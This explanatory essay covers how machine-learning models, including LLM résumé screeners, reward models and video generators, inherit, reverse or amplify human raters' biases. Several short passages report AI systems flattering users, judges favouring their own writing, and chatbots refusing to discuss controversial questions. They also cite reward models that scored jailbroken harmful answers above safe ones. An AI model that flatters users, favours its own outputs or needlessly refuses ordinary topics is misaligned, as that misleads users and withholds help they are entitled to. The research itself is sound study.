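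Suppose 300 men and 300 women apply to the imaginary college with identical files. After talking to them, the tutors can tell that a third of each sex have a 90% chance of passing the course, a third have a 60% chance and a third have a 30% chance. They admit men with at least a 50% chance but require 80% from women. They therefore admit 200 men, of whom 150 pass, and 100 women, of whom 90 pass. A model's predictions for people with this file depend on its label:

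| What the model predicts | Whose records it learns from | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | admitted students | 75% | 90% |
| Being admitted | all applicants | 67% | 33% |
| Being admitted and passing | all applicants | 50% | 30% |

The first model ranks these women above the men, although it would have given both 75% if the tutors had held everyone to the standard they set for men. The second model copies the tutors' bias. The third does too, because its label counts every rejection by the tutors as a failure. Rambachan and Roth's proof that a model of past decisions inherits bias extends to labels of this kind.

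A reversed bias is still an error. If the college had admitted everyone, 60% of each sex would have passed, so the first model overrates the men by 15 points and the women by 30. The theorem also compares only more prejudiced selectors with less prejudiced ones. It doesn't guarantee that a model will rank the disfavored group higher overall, since the group's files may differ in other ways.

Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on records of more than 350,000 police searches in New York from 2008 to 2013. They simulated increasingly biased officers by removing some searches from the data, and they hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the models. As the simulated bias against African Americans grew, a model predicting whether a search would find contraband placed fewer of them in the riskier half. Models predicting whether officers would search someone, or whether they would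 both search and find contraband, placed more of them there. The simulated officers followed the rule assumed in the theory, so the test shows that the effect can occur in realistic data, but not that real officers' bias produces it.

### What breaks the reversal

Small changes to the college example can remove the women's advantage or turn it into a disadvantage:

- **The tutors know only what is in the files.** They then have no hidden information to select on, and admitted men and women with the same file pass at the same rate.
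- **The examiners are biased too.** If they fail a quarter of the women who deserve to pass, the women's pass rate drops from 90% to 67.5%, below the men's 75%.
- **The tutors are bad at judging women.** If they can't tell which women are promising and admit 100 at random, only 60 pass, and the model favors men. Rambachan and Roth's theorem covers a higher bar, and they warn that other kinds of discrimination may have different effects.
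- **The model can't see sex.** It then predicts 80% for everyone with this file. If other features partly reveal sex, the gap between men's and women's average predictions can move in either direction.

Random noise in the tutors' judgments does not by itself invalidate the result, as long as the noise is unrelated to the applicants' quality and its distribution meets a technical condition.

Li and colleagues' hiring data suggest that the reversal may be uncommon in practice. Their hiring model learned only from people who had been interviewed, yet it would have more than halved the Black and Hispanic share of interviews. One likely reason is that the recruiters had little useful hidden information. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and applicants chosen by the strictest recruiters did no better afterwards than those chosen by the most lenient, as they should have if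 the strict recruiters had been spotting hidden talent. This doesn't contradict the theorem, but switching to outcome labels would not have helped minority applicants here.

Bias reversal can also cost an employer money. Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, compared the profits from two models of applicants in a disadvantaged group, one predicting whether they were qualified and the other whether a prejudiced selector would accept them. If hiring from the group at random would lose money, and some technical conditions hold, the two models are equally profitable at exactly one level of prejudice. Predicting qualification is more profitable below that level and less profitable above it.

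The college example shows why. Suppose the college gains 1 point for each admitted student who passes and loses 2 for each who fails, so an applicant needs a two-thirds chance of passing to be worth admitting. The first model gives the 300 women a 90% chance, so the college admits them all. Then 180 pass and 120 fail, for a net loss of 60 points. If the college treats the second model's 33% as their chance of passing, it admits none of them and loses nothing. The college does better with the model that copied the prejudice, but it rejects 180 women who would have passed.

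### When inconsistent recruiters help

Noise can also help a model do better than the people whose decisions it learned from. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) models recruiters who are biased toward a weaker type of applicant but sometimes choose a stronger type because of their mood or some other irrelevant influence. The label is 1 for applicants who received a job offer and 0 for everyone else, including those the recruiters never interviewed. The third row of the college table uses the same kind of label.

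Suppose the stronger type would pass the interview 60% of the time and the weaker type 30%. If the recruiters pick the stronger applicant in 40% of cases, 24% of the stronger applicants in the data get offers (0.4 × 0.6), compared with 18% of the weaker ones (0.6 × 0.3). The model then picks the stronger applicant every time. If the recruiters pick the stronger applicant in only 20% of cases, the figures are 12% and 24%, and the model always picks the weaker one, which makes it worse than the recruiters.

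In this example, the model improves on the recruiters only if they choose the stronger type more than a third of the time. This is compatible with Rambachan and Roth's result, because more prejudice still lowers the model's predictions for the stronger type. But a good interview record can outweigh being chosen less often. If the label recorded only the recruiters' choices, it would contain no interview record, and removing the noise would make the bias more consistent, as it did with the tutors.

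The theory in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) also implies that a close fit to past decisions may be a bad sign, because the fit is poorest where the recruiters were noisy and the model has the most to correct. The paper adds that experts' labels may make worse training data than expected if the experts are too consistent.

The 2020 paper also reports a field experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained an algorithm on four years of applications to predict who would get an offer, leaving out names and, generally, demographic data. The algorithm then scored about 40,000 new applicants and estimated that about 800 had at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of the 800 automatically got an interview, while the other half went through the usual human screening. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

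Human screeners interviewed about half of the 800 anyway, and about a fifth withdrew. The remaining 30% were applicants the algorithm selected but the screeners would have rejected. Of these, 37% passed their interviews. They were 14% more likely to pass than applicants selected by both the algorithm and the screeners, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by how much code they added and deleted. The algorithm also increased hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less selective colleges and people without a referral.

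The experiment is strong evidence that a model trained on a company's past selections can choose better than its recruiters and include more of the people they overlooked, but weaker evidence that noise was the reason. Cowgill reports that the largest gains came from applicants whom recruiters had judged inconsistently, though the draft's section on the role of noise contains only a heading. The offers also depended on the company's interviewers, who could have been biased too. In the theory, if their bias is large enough, no amount of noise in the recruiters' choices can correct it.

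Cowgill also found that the algorithm's weights did not reliably show which applicants it helped. An algorithm can mark down inexperienced applicants and still help them if human screeners marked them down more.

### Trying people the data say little about

Cowgill's recruiters tried unusual applicants by accident, but a program can do so on purpose. Li and colleagues built a model that ranks applicants by an optimistic estimate:

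score = predicted chance of being hired + a bonus for uncertainty

Suppose two applicants each have a predicted chance of 10%. One resembles thousands of past applicants and gets a bonus of 1 point, while the other has an unusual background and gets 8. The model selects the second for an interview, a choice computer scientists call exploration. It then adds the result to its training data, so its predictions for similar applicants become more certain and their bonus shrinks.

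Li and colleagues compared this model with the company's recruiters and with an ordinary model that ignored uncertainty:

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Share eventually hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring model chose more Black and Hispanic applicants even though it had no diversity target. The company had less data on people like them, so predictions of how they would do were less certain, and the model favored them for that reason. A version without data on race, ethnicity or gender still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

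The company used neither model. Li and colleagues ran both on past applications, so they had to estimate how often applicants whom a model would have chosen but recruiters had rejected would have been hired. They based these estimates on similar applicants who were interviewed. This is reasonable only if the recruiters had little information that wasn't in the data, which the comparison of strict and lenient recruiters supports. Exploration also can't repair a biased outcome label. If the company's interviewers underrated Black applicants, interviewing more of them would only teach the model that penalty more precisely.

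### Language models as résumé screeners

Employers can now ask a general language model whether to interview someone. The model was trained on large amounts of text and then trained further, but not on that employer's past decisions. If such models simply absorbed past employers' prejudices from that text, we would expect them to favor white applicants and often men.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except for a typically Black or typically white name. Only GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored white names. It said yes to them more often by 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap the paper cites from a field experiment with human employers. The 13 models from 2024 onward either showed no clear gap or favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men, while most of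 the newer models favored women. The study includes only one model from 2023, so it can't show that other models of that period had the same biases.

Other audits have found biases like those of the newer models. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that adding realistic details, such as a company's name and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced gaps of up to 12% in interview rates, consistently favoring Black and female candidates. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes David Rozado's evaluation of 22 models across 70 professions, in which nearly all the models favored women.

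But the direction of the bias varies. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) used 332,044 real job advertisements and found that most of the mid-sized open models it tested favored men, especially for better-paid jobs. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that the effects of race and gender depended on the model and the résumé. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the same models that rated women as more qualified and were more likely to hire them also recommended paying them less than men with the same résumé. A simple prejudice against women copied from past employers would not explain that combination.

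Researchers have looked for the source of the bias by comparing base models, which have learned only to continue text, with post-trained models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and behave well. Post-training uses example answers and often human or AI preferences. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten matched pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and the disability penalty 2.5 times as large.

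Those multiples probably overstate how much post-training changed the models' preferences, because the base models chose almost at random, which makes every influence on their choices look small. Post-training also multiplied the weight on qualifications by 3.4 to 4.5. Relative to qualifications, being female or Black counted only somewhat more after post-training than before, and being disabled counted less.

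In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) made a similar comparison with ten other pairs and found a different pattern. Post-training slightly raised callback rates for Black and female applicants, but a few unusual models accounted for most of the change. It more consistently lowered callback rates for applicants over 45, by 3.6 percentage points relative to applicants under 35. For Olmo 3, a model whose intermediate versions are public, they traced this age bias to the stage in which the model learns from example answers. That stage usually comes before training on preferences, so a reward model is unlikely to have caused the bias.

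The example answers may also explain part of the disability penalty. Wang and colleagues found that, in the safety-related examples used to train Olmo 3, conversations supporting the equal standing of disabled people were 34% less common than those about gender and 40% less common than those about race. This is consistent with models learning whom to favor from such examples, but it is a correlation in one family of models.

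Some of AI screeners' preferences have no obvious counterpart in past hiring. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found that AI screeners preferred cover letters by some AI models over others, regardless of the candidate's quality, and tended to favor their own writing. The study traced this mainly to stylistic features that the screeners rewarded or penalized.

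These audits show that a screening model can have a bias it didn't learn from the employer using it, and that this bias can run against employers' usual prejudices. A model that favors women may still be copying human judgments, though from people other than the recruiters it replaces. People wrote the text it learned from, and developers chose the examples and preferences used in its post-training.

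"Bias in, bias out" holds most reliably when the labels record the judges' decisions and the judges consistently undervalue the same people. It does not always hold for training on human data, because outcome labels can weaken or even reverse a bias, and a model's other training can introduce preferences that the judges never had.

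## In what sense is a reward model a model of past raters?

A standard reward model learns almost entirely from decision labels. Developers fit it much as Waters and Miikkulainen fitted GRADE, so it can copy a bias for the same reasons. But developers use its scores very differently than a college does, and this difference cancels some biases and enlarges others.

### From choices to scores

A rater reads a prompt, such as a question about mortgages, and two responses to it, A and B, and marks the better one. The reward model has to give each response a score, although no rater ever supplied one. To get from choices to scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a positive strength, and A's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength:

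P(A chosen) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Writing each strength as e^score and dividing the top and bottom by A's strength turns this into the logistic function of the gap between the scores:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = score of A − score of B

Equal scores give A a 50% chance. A lead of 1 point gives it 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives it 95%.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to reach the same formula. A rater's impression of each response is its score plus a random error, and the rater picks the response with the better impression. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of picking A is exactly the one above. On this account, all raters have the same underlying preferences and disagree only because of random error.

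Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. In practice the procedure minimizes a loss, the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = sum over all comparisons of log(1 + e^(−(score of chosen response − score of rejected response)))

A comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Most reward models still use this loss, according to *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026).

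The loss contains no term for whether a response is true or useful. If raters pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, the loss falls when the wrong answer's score rises. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of this case and describes preference data as judgments that people make under instructions, in a cultural context and often in a hurry.

### The same regression as GRADE's

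Suppose the score is a weighted sum of a response's features. The gap between two responses is then the same weighted sum applied to the differences between their features. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, fitting the weights is therefore logistic regression on those differences. GRADE used logistic regression too, with one application's total in place of the gap:

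| | GRADE | Standard reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What it scores | an application | a response to a prompt |
| Label | admitted or rejected | which of two responses a rater chose |
| Input to the logistic function | the application's total | the gap between two scores |
| Features | 427, defined by its creators | often thousands, learned by a language model |

Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number. The features are the numbers the model computes just before that layer. Liu and colleagues list 768 of them for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. Training adjusts the features as well as the weights, so nobody can read through them the way one could read through GRADE's 58 features.

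A reward model therefore probably has proxies. Isley and colleagues could identify applicants' gender almost perfectly from text embeddings, which are similar to the features a reward model uses. If raters consistently favor a certain kind of response, the model's features probably carry enough information for it to learn that preference, even if nobody has a name for it.

### Agreement on new comparisons

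Developers test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of the training data. The agreement rate is how often the model gives the higher score to the response the rater chose. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports such a test for InstructGPT, an early set of OpenAI models that followed users' instructions. OpenAI's researchers divided their raters, about 40 contractors, into five groups. They trained each reward model on comparisons from four groups and tested it on comparisons from the fifth.

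The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the raters they had learned from, and 69.6% of those made by other raters. The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a reward model could predict a new rater's choice almost as well as another rater's choice could. This is good evidence that the models had learned something the raters had in common, but it can't show whether that was good judgment or a shared bias.

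An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it. A good result shows that the model suits those people, but they may not be judging what the developers care about. Raters picked the best of four responses, so two people guessing would agree 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with the hired raters only 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on a task about the sentiment of a text.

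### Two groups, one score

Suppose 80% of raters choose response A over B nine times in ten, and the other 20% choose it one time in ten. With many comparisons, A wins

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

or 74% of them. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals this share, so the gap between the scores is log(0.74 / 0.26), or about 1.05. Nothing in that number records that there were two groups. Very different sets of raters would produce the same gap:

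| Raters | A wins | Score gap | Same rater repeats the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choose A 74% of the time | 74% | 1.05 | 62% |
| 80% choose A nine times in ten, 20% one time in ten | 74% | 1.05 | 82% |
| 74% always choose A, 26% always choose B | 74% | 1.05 | 100% |

In the top row, raters differ only by chance, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. In the bottom row, each rater's judgment is fixed, and a majority consistently prefers one option while a minority prefers the other. Two raters picked at random agree 62% of the time in every row, so comparing different people's judgments would not distinguish the cases, but asking the same people to judge the same pair twice would.

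Developers have often asked only one rater about each comparison. To save money, OpenAI collected a single contractor's judgment for most InstructGPT comparisons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the project still usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more of them. When developers do collect several labels, according to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems keep only the majority vote, which makes a 74% majority look the same as a unanimous one.

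The agreement rate doesn't show the split either. In the two-group example, a reward model that scores A higher matches 74% of all choices, the most any model could match. It matches 90% of the majority's choices but only 10% of the minority's.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) develop a general theory of this problem. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater was. They prove that, with enough data and no limit on the scores a model can learn, training ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average.

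Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college. Its users compare responses with and without information about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, and 80% of the users come from high-income families. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the information makes a response 1 point less useful to a high-income student and 20 points more useful to a low-income student. Including it adds 3.2 points on average, but the response that includes it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model gives it the lower score. A comparison records which response a rater liked better, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

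The problem does not arise if the hidden differences between raters behave like random noise that is the same for every response. In that case, the scores rank responses by average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to people with the strongest feelings could be dangerous.

Borda counts can also depend on which responses are compared. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B. A third response is a copy of B with a spelling mistake, and everyone ranks it just below B. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and the copy every time, so its average is 70%. B's fitted score is therefore about 0.3 points higher than A's, although most raters prefer A to B. Halpern and colleagues consider near-duplicates a natural risk for reward models, because a language model often writes many slightly different versions of the same answer.

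Later work tries to distinguish between raters. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying the types of rater requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise choices. Another approach is to record who made each choice. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses reward models that learn a few basic scores and, for each rater, a separate set of weights on those scores. The developer still has to decide whose preferences prevail, but does so visibly, by picking a voting rule to combine the raters' rankings.

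### When training pursues the score

A college compares its scores with a cutoff, and the applicants stay as they were. A policy changes in order to earn higher scores. To keep it from drifting into strange responses that the reward model can't judge accurately, developers usually subtract a penalty:

objective = average score − β × distance from the starting model

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the policy that maximizes this objective. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. For any two responses, this means

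new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(gap/β)

With a gap of 1.05 and β at 0.1, the multiplier is e^10.5, or about 36,000. If the starting model was equally likely to write A and B, the trained policy writes A 99.997% of the time. The strength of the penalty makes a large difference:

| Penalty strength β | Policy writes A, if 51% of choices favor it | Policy writes A, if 74% of choices favor it |
|---|---|---|
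| 1 | 51% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 99.997% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% |

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the 51% case without a penalty to show how a bare majority can eliminate every other answer. Its experiments included penalty strengths of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. In the Pell Grant example, a strength of 0.1 would make the odds a million to one against the response about grants, even though one user in five wanted it.

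Some of this amplification is deliberate. Rafailov and colleagues observe that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a chatbot to repeat it in half of its answers. When 74% of raters prefer the correct response, a chatbot that gives it almost every time is better than one that gives it 74% of the time. But training doesn't distinguish a good reason for preferring A from a prejudice in its favor, and neither does a model of an admissions committee.

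The policy can also have biases that its raters did not. If the starting model wrote A nine times as often as B, then even with β at 1 the trained policy would write A 96% of the time, although raters chose A only 74% of the time. Xiao and colleagues show that this distortion remains even when the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly, because the penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model.

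These figures describe an ideal endpoint. Actual shifts can be smaller or larger, because training often stops earlier and developers may rescale the scores. But experimental evidence supports the direction of the effect. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. They had public reward models score 64 responses that accepted the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then grouped the questions by which kind of response scored higher on average.

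They then had a language model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses increased agreement with the error on questions where agreeing had scored higher, and reduced it on the others.

Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization, proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on the raters' choices in a single stage, using the same Bradley-Terry formula. The policy's probabilities, relative to those of the starting model, serve as the scores. The policy is therefore still a model of the raters, but there is no separate reward model to inspect. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this method has the same aggregation problem, since it offers no theory of whose preferences count.

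### Why a flat penalty would cancel

If a reward model copied the penalty at St George's and took 15 points off every response to a user with a non-European name, any two responses to the same user would both lose 15 points. The gap between them would stay the same, and so would the policy.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that two sets of scores predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. Raters could not have taught the model the penalty anyway, because they compare two responses to the same prompt, never responses to different users. The overall level of the scores is arbitrary. OpenAI's researchers shifted the InstructGPT scores so that responses written by the raters averaged zero, which did not change the loss.

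At a college, the same penalty changes who gets in because applicants compete for places. It could also matter for a chatbot if a developer compared scores across users, for instance by discarding every conversation that scored below a fixed cutoff.

A preference between responses does not cancel out. Demir and colleagues imagine a reward model that scores friendly answers higher if the prompt mentions one group, and plain lists higher if it mentions another. Suppose that raters reading a request for career advice choose the cautious answer over the ambitious one 50% of the time when the user is a man and 55% of the time when she is a woman. That difference would be hard to detect among the raters, and a reward model that matched their choices would score the cautious answer only 0.2 points above the ambitious one for women. But if β is 0.1 and the policy was equally likely to give either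 answer before training, it will afterward give the cautious answer to men half the time and to women 88% of the time.

A group penalty also affects training when the group appears in the responses instead of the prompt. For example, a manager might ask which of two applicants to interview, and one response might name Emily and the other Lakisha. A penalty for one of the names then creates a gap between the rewards for the two responses, which training magnifies like any other gap.

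Training methods that put scores on a common scale can enlarge small biases further. GRPO, one such algorithm, standardizes the scores of all the responses it samples for a prompt. If half are cautious and half are ambitious, and no other difference affects their scores, the standardized scores are +1 and −1 whether the original gap was 0.2 or 2. Demir and colleagues found that standard training of this kind raised the overall quality of responses but also widened the quality gaps between demographic groups.

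Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, argues that any two reward models with the same rankings would have the same effect on a policy. This is true of flat penalties but not in general, because under the standard objective it matters how much higher one response scores than another, as well as which one scores higher.

### Raters with instructions

As far as anyone knows, the assessors at St George's applied their own standards, whereas raters usually apply someone else's. OpenAI gave its InstructGPT contractors detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. It also chose them partly for how often they agreed with its researchers on a test. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that the models therefore reflect the researchers' preferences as well as the raters'.

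Changing the instructions would have changed the labels. OpenAI told the raters to put helpfulness to the user first while it was collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The instructions also encouraged raters to reward responses that admitted uncertainty, and the researchers suspected that this had gone too far. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. If they were right, the raters followed their instructions and the reward model reproduced their judgments accurately, so the fault lay in the instructions.

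The instructions given to raters can also be a hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which some raters had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness choices scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the jailbreaks, and a model trained only on the harmlessness choices did so for 4%. A model trained on both, with no record of which instructions each rater had followed, averaged two fairly clear policies and scored the harmful answer higher for 25%.

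Raters also differ from admissions tutors in that they judge responses rather than people, so no author loses a place when a response is rejected. Prejudice against people can still enter through the user's name or dialect, or through the people a response describes, but raters may show other biases that have little to do with any group, such as a taste for long or flattering answers. Someone turned away by a biased admissions program may complain, but a user who gets a slightly worse answer because of a biased reward model will probably never see the better one.

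### When a model replaces the rater

Collecting human choices is slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model choose instead. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) describe an influential version of this method from the AI company Anthropic. They wrote around ten principles, which they called a constitution, and used them in two stages.

Bai and colleagues began with a model trained to be helpful using human ratings, and gave it prompts that invited harmful answers. The model criticized its answers according to a principle and rewrote them, and the researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the new model wrote pairs of responses, and a judge model chose the better response in each pair according to a principle, in a multiple-choice format. The researchers used these choices as the harmlessness labels and trained a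 reward model on them in the usual way.

No person labeled any response as harmful for this training, but people influenced almost every other step. The judge had learned from text written by people, and some versions had also learned from raters' choices about helpfulness. Researchers chose the principles, in what Bai and colleagues call a "fairly ad hoc" way, and wrote sample answers to show the models what to do. Crowdworkers had written many of the harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues then trained the reward model on a mix of human labels for helpfulness and the judge's labels for harmlessness.

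People also decided whether the method had worked. Bai and colleagues tested possible judges on 438 comparisons for which researchers had already picked the better response, and crowdworkers compared the finished chatbots. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which studied AI feedback on three writing tasks, compared ways of prompting the judge by how well its choices matched human preferences. It then reported success because people liked the resulting models about as much as models trained on human labels. A judge that a developer selects for its agreement with human raters is an indirect model of those raters, and the reward model trained on its choices is one step further removed from them.

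An AI judge is a second-hand copy of human raters, and may not be a faithful one. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), AI judges preferred flattering responses about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. An AI judge is also more consistent than a crowd of raters. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats the common description of human feedback as noisy but low in bias, and of AI feedback as the reverse. This understates the bias of human raters, given what selectors did at St George's and elsewhere, but the point about noise is sound. If a judge's principle is flawed, or the judge misinterprets it, every label will tend to contain the same error, and no dissenting rater will offset it.

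The best argument for the method is that people can read the principles. Bai and colleagues point out that ordinary training uses tens of thousands of human labels, and that nobody can work out what they add up to, even when the developer publishes them. But anyone can criticize principles that fit in ten sentences. A developer can also change a principle and generate new labels without hiring people to judge everything again.

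In Bai and colleagues' earlier work, crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the resulting chatbot often refused to discuss controversial questions. They decided that their new model should explain its objections instead, and designed its training accordingly. This replaced the raters' unrecorded preference with a written decision that others could dispute. Shapira and colleagues also see their results as support for explicit rules and AI feedback, because they trace the growth of flattery to raters' preferences and not to a fault in how reward models learn.

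Written principles only partly determine how a judge will apply them. Halpern and colleagues note that a constitution itself combines different people's views, and that someone must use discretion when its principles conflict. Bai and colleagues admit that automating the choices could make decisions harder to see, and partly for this reason they had the judge write out its reasoning. One of their instructions asks a model to find whatever is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal" in a response. Few people would object to that list, but the model learned what the words cover from human writing and human ratings. If it labels one dialect toxic more readily than another, the bias will be visible only in its choices.

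## Which biases have been found in reward models, and whose are they?

A reward model's biases may come from its raters or from the language or image model it was built from, which had already learned from huge amounts of text or pictures. To separate the two sources, researchers can examine the raters' choices, compare the reward model with the model it started as, or train several reward models that differ in only one respect. Most studies use only some of these methods.

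### From raters' choices to videos

Developers often tune video generators with reward models that score still images, and they train those reward models on people's choices between pairs of images. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete attempt to trace bias through this process. It follows preferences about gender and ethnicity from the raters' choices to the reward models and then to the videos. This is the closest parallel to the admissions cases, with the raters in the place of the St George's panel and the reward model in the place of Franglen's program.

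Cai and colleagues began with HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, two public collections of choices in which people saw two images made for the same caption and picked the better match. They used AI models to find comparisons in which one image showed a man and the other a woman, doing any of 42 activities such as baking or fishing. HPDv2 had usable comparisons for 26 activities, and its raters chose the man more often in 18. Pick-a-Pic had usable comparisons for 18 activities, and its raters chose the woman more often in 11.

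These counts are weaker evidence than they look. If raters had no preference and each activity were a coin toss, men would win 18 or more of 26 activities about 4% of the time. Women would win 11 or more of 18 about 24% of the time, so the Pick-a-Pic result could easily be chance. The comparisons also weren't counterfactual tests, because the two images could differ in much more than the person's sex. Raters may have picked a man because that image was sharper, or because the caption asked for a man. Cai and colleagues do not report excluding such captions.

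Cai and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on three reward models that developers had built from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. They generated 100 pictures for each combination of activity, ethnicity and gender, and had each reward model score the pictures against a caption that did not mention gender. The score gap in the table is the average for men minus the average for women, in standard deviations. The last column gives the share of men in videos from a generator tuned with each reward model. Before tuning, that share was 90%.

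| Model | Raters' choices behind it | Score gap | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (starting model) | none | −0.07 | not tested |
| HPSv2.0 | HPDv2, men ahead in 18 of 26 activities | +0.60 | 96% |
| PickScore | Pick-a-Pic, women ahead in 11 of 18 | −0.12 | 69% |
| HPSv2.1 | a newer, unreleased collection | −0.10 | 61% |

HPSv2.0 is the clearest case of copying. On average, CLIP slightly favored images of women, whereas HPSv2.0 strongly favored images of men in all seven ethnic groups tested. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.60 means an image of a man would outscore one of a woman about two thirds of the time. The preference must have come from training on HPDv2, because CLIP, the starting model, did not have it.

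The other two reward models differed from CLIP by so little that chance could explain it, so their slight preference for women may come from CLIP. Cai and colleagues conclude that reward models inherit and amplify the preferences in their data. The gender results support inheritance only for HPSv2.0. Amplification is hard to check because the researchers measure the raters' preference by counting activities and the reward models' preference in standard deviations.

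In the last stage, Cai and colleagues tuned the same video generator separately with each of three reward models. They asked for videos of subjects such as an East Asian person baking cookies, and used three AI models to judge whether each video showed a man or a woman. These judgments had a correlation of 0.89 with those of human annotators.

With HPSv2.0, the share of men rose from 90% to 96%, as expected if the generator was picking up the raters' preference. But most of the imbalance was there before any reward model affected the generator. Cai and colleagues suspect that it came from the image model the generator was built on. It probably did not come from the training videos, because they found slightly more women than men doing the 42 activities in a large collection of those videos.

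PickScore and HPSv2.1 favored women only slightly, yet tuning a generator with either one cut the share of men by 20 to 30 percentage points. Cai and colleagues did not tune a generator with CLIP alone, so we can't tell whether the raters' choices contributed to this drop or whether CLIP's own slight preference would have been enough. The effect of HPSv2.1 seems to depend on how developers use it. T2V-Turbo-V1, a released generator tuned with HPSv2.1 and two other models, showed 92% men, slightly more than the 88% shown by the generator it was based on.

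Cai and colleagues then ran an experiment in which they supplied the labels themselves. They assembled 2.94 million pairs of images, each showing a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. In one version of the data the man always won, and in the other the woman always won. They trained a reward model from CLIP on each version, then tuned the generator with it:

| Labels | Score gap | Men in the videos |
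|---|---|---|
| The man always wins | +1.53 | 98% |
| The woman always wins | −0.74 | 65% |

The two versions differed only in which image won, so this is strong evidence that a preference in the labels can pass through a reward model and change what a generator produces. It doesn't show how much of the bias in ordinary generators comes from real raters, who are never so one-sided. The size of the score gap also predicted the final effect poorly. A reward model with a gap of −0.74 left about as many men in the videos as PickScore did with a gap of −0.12.

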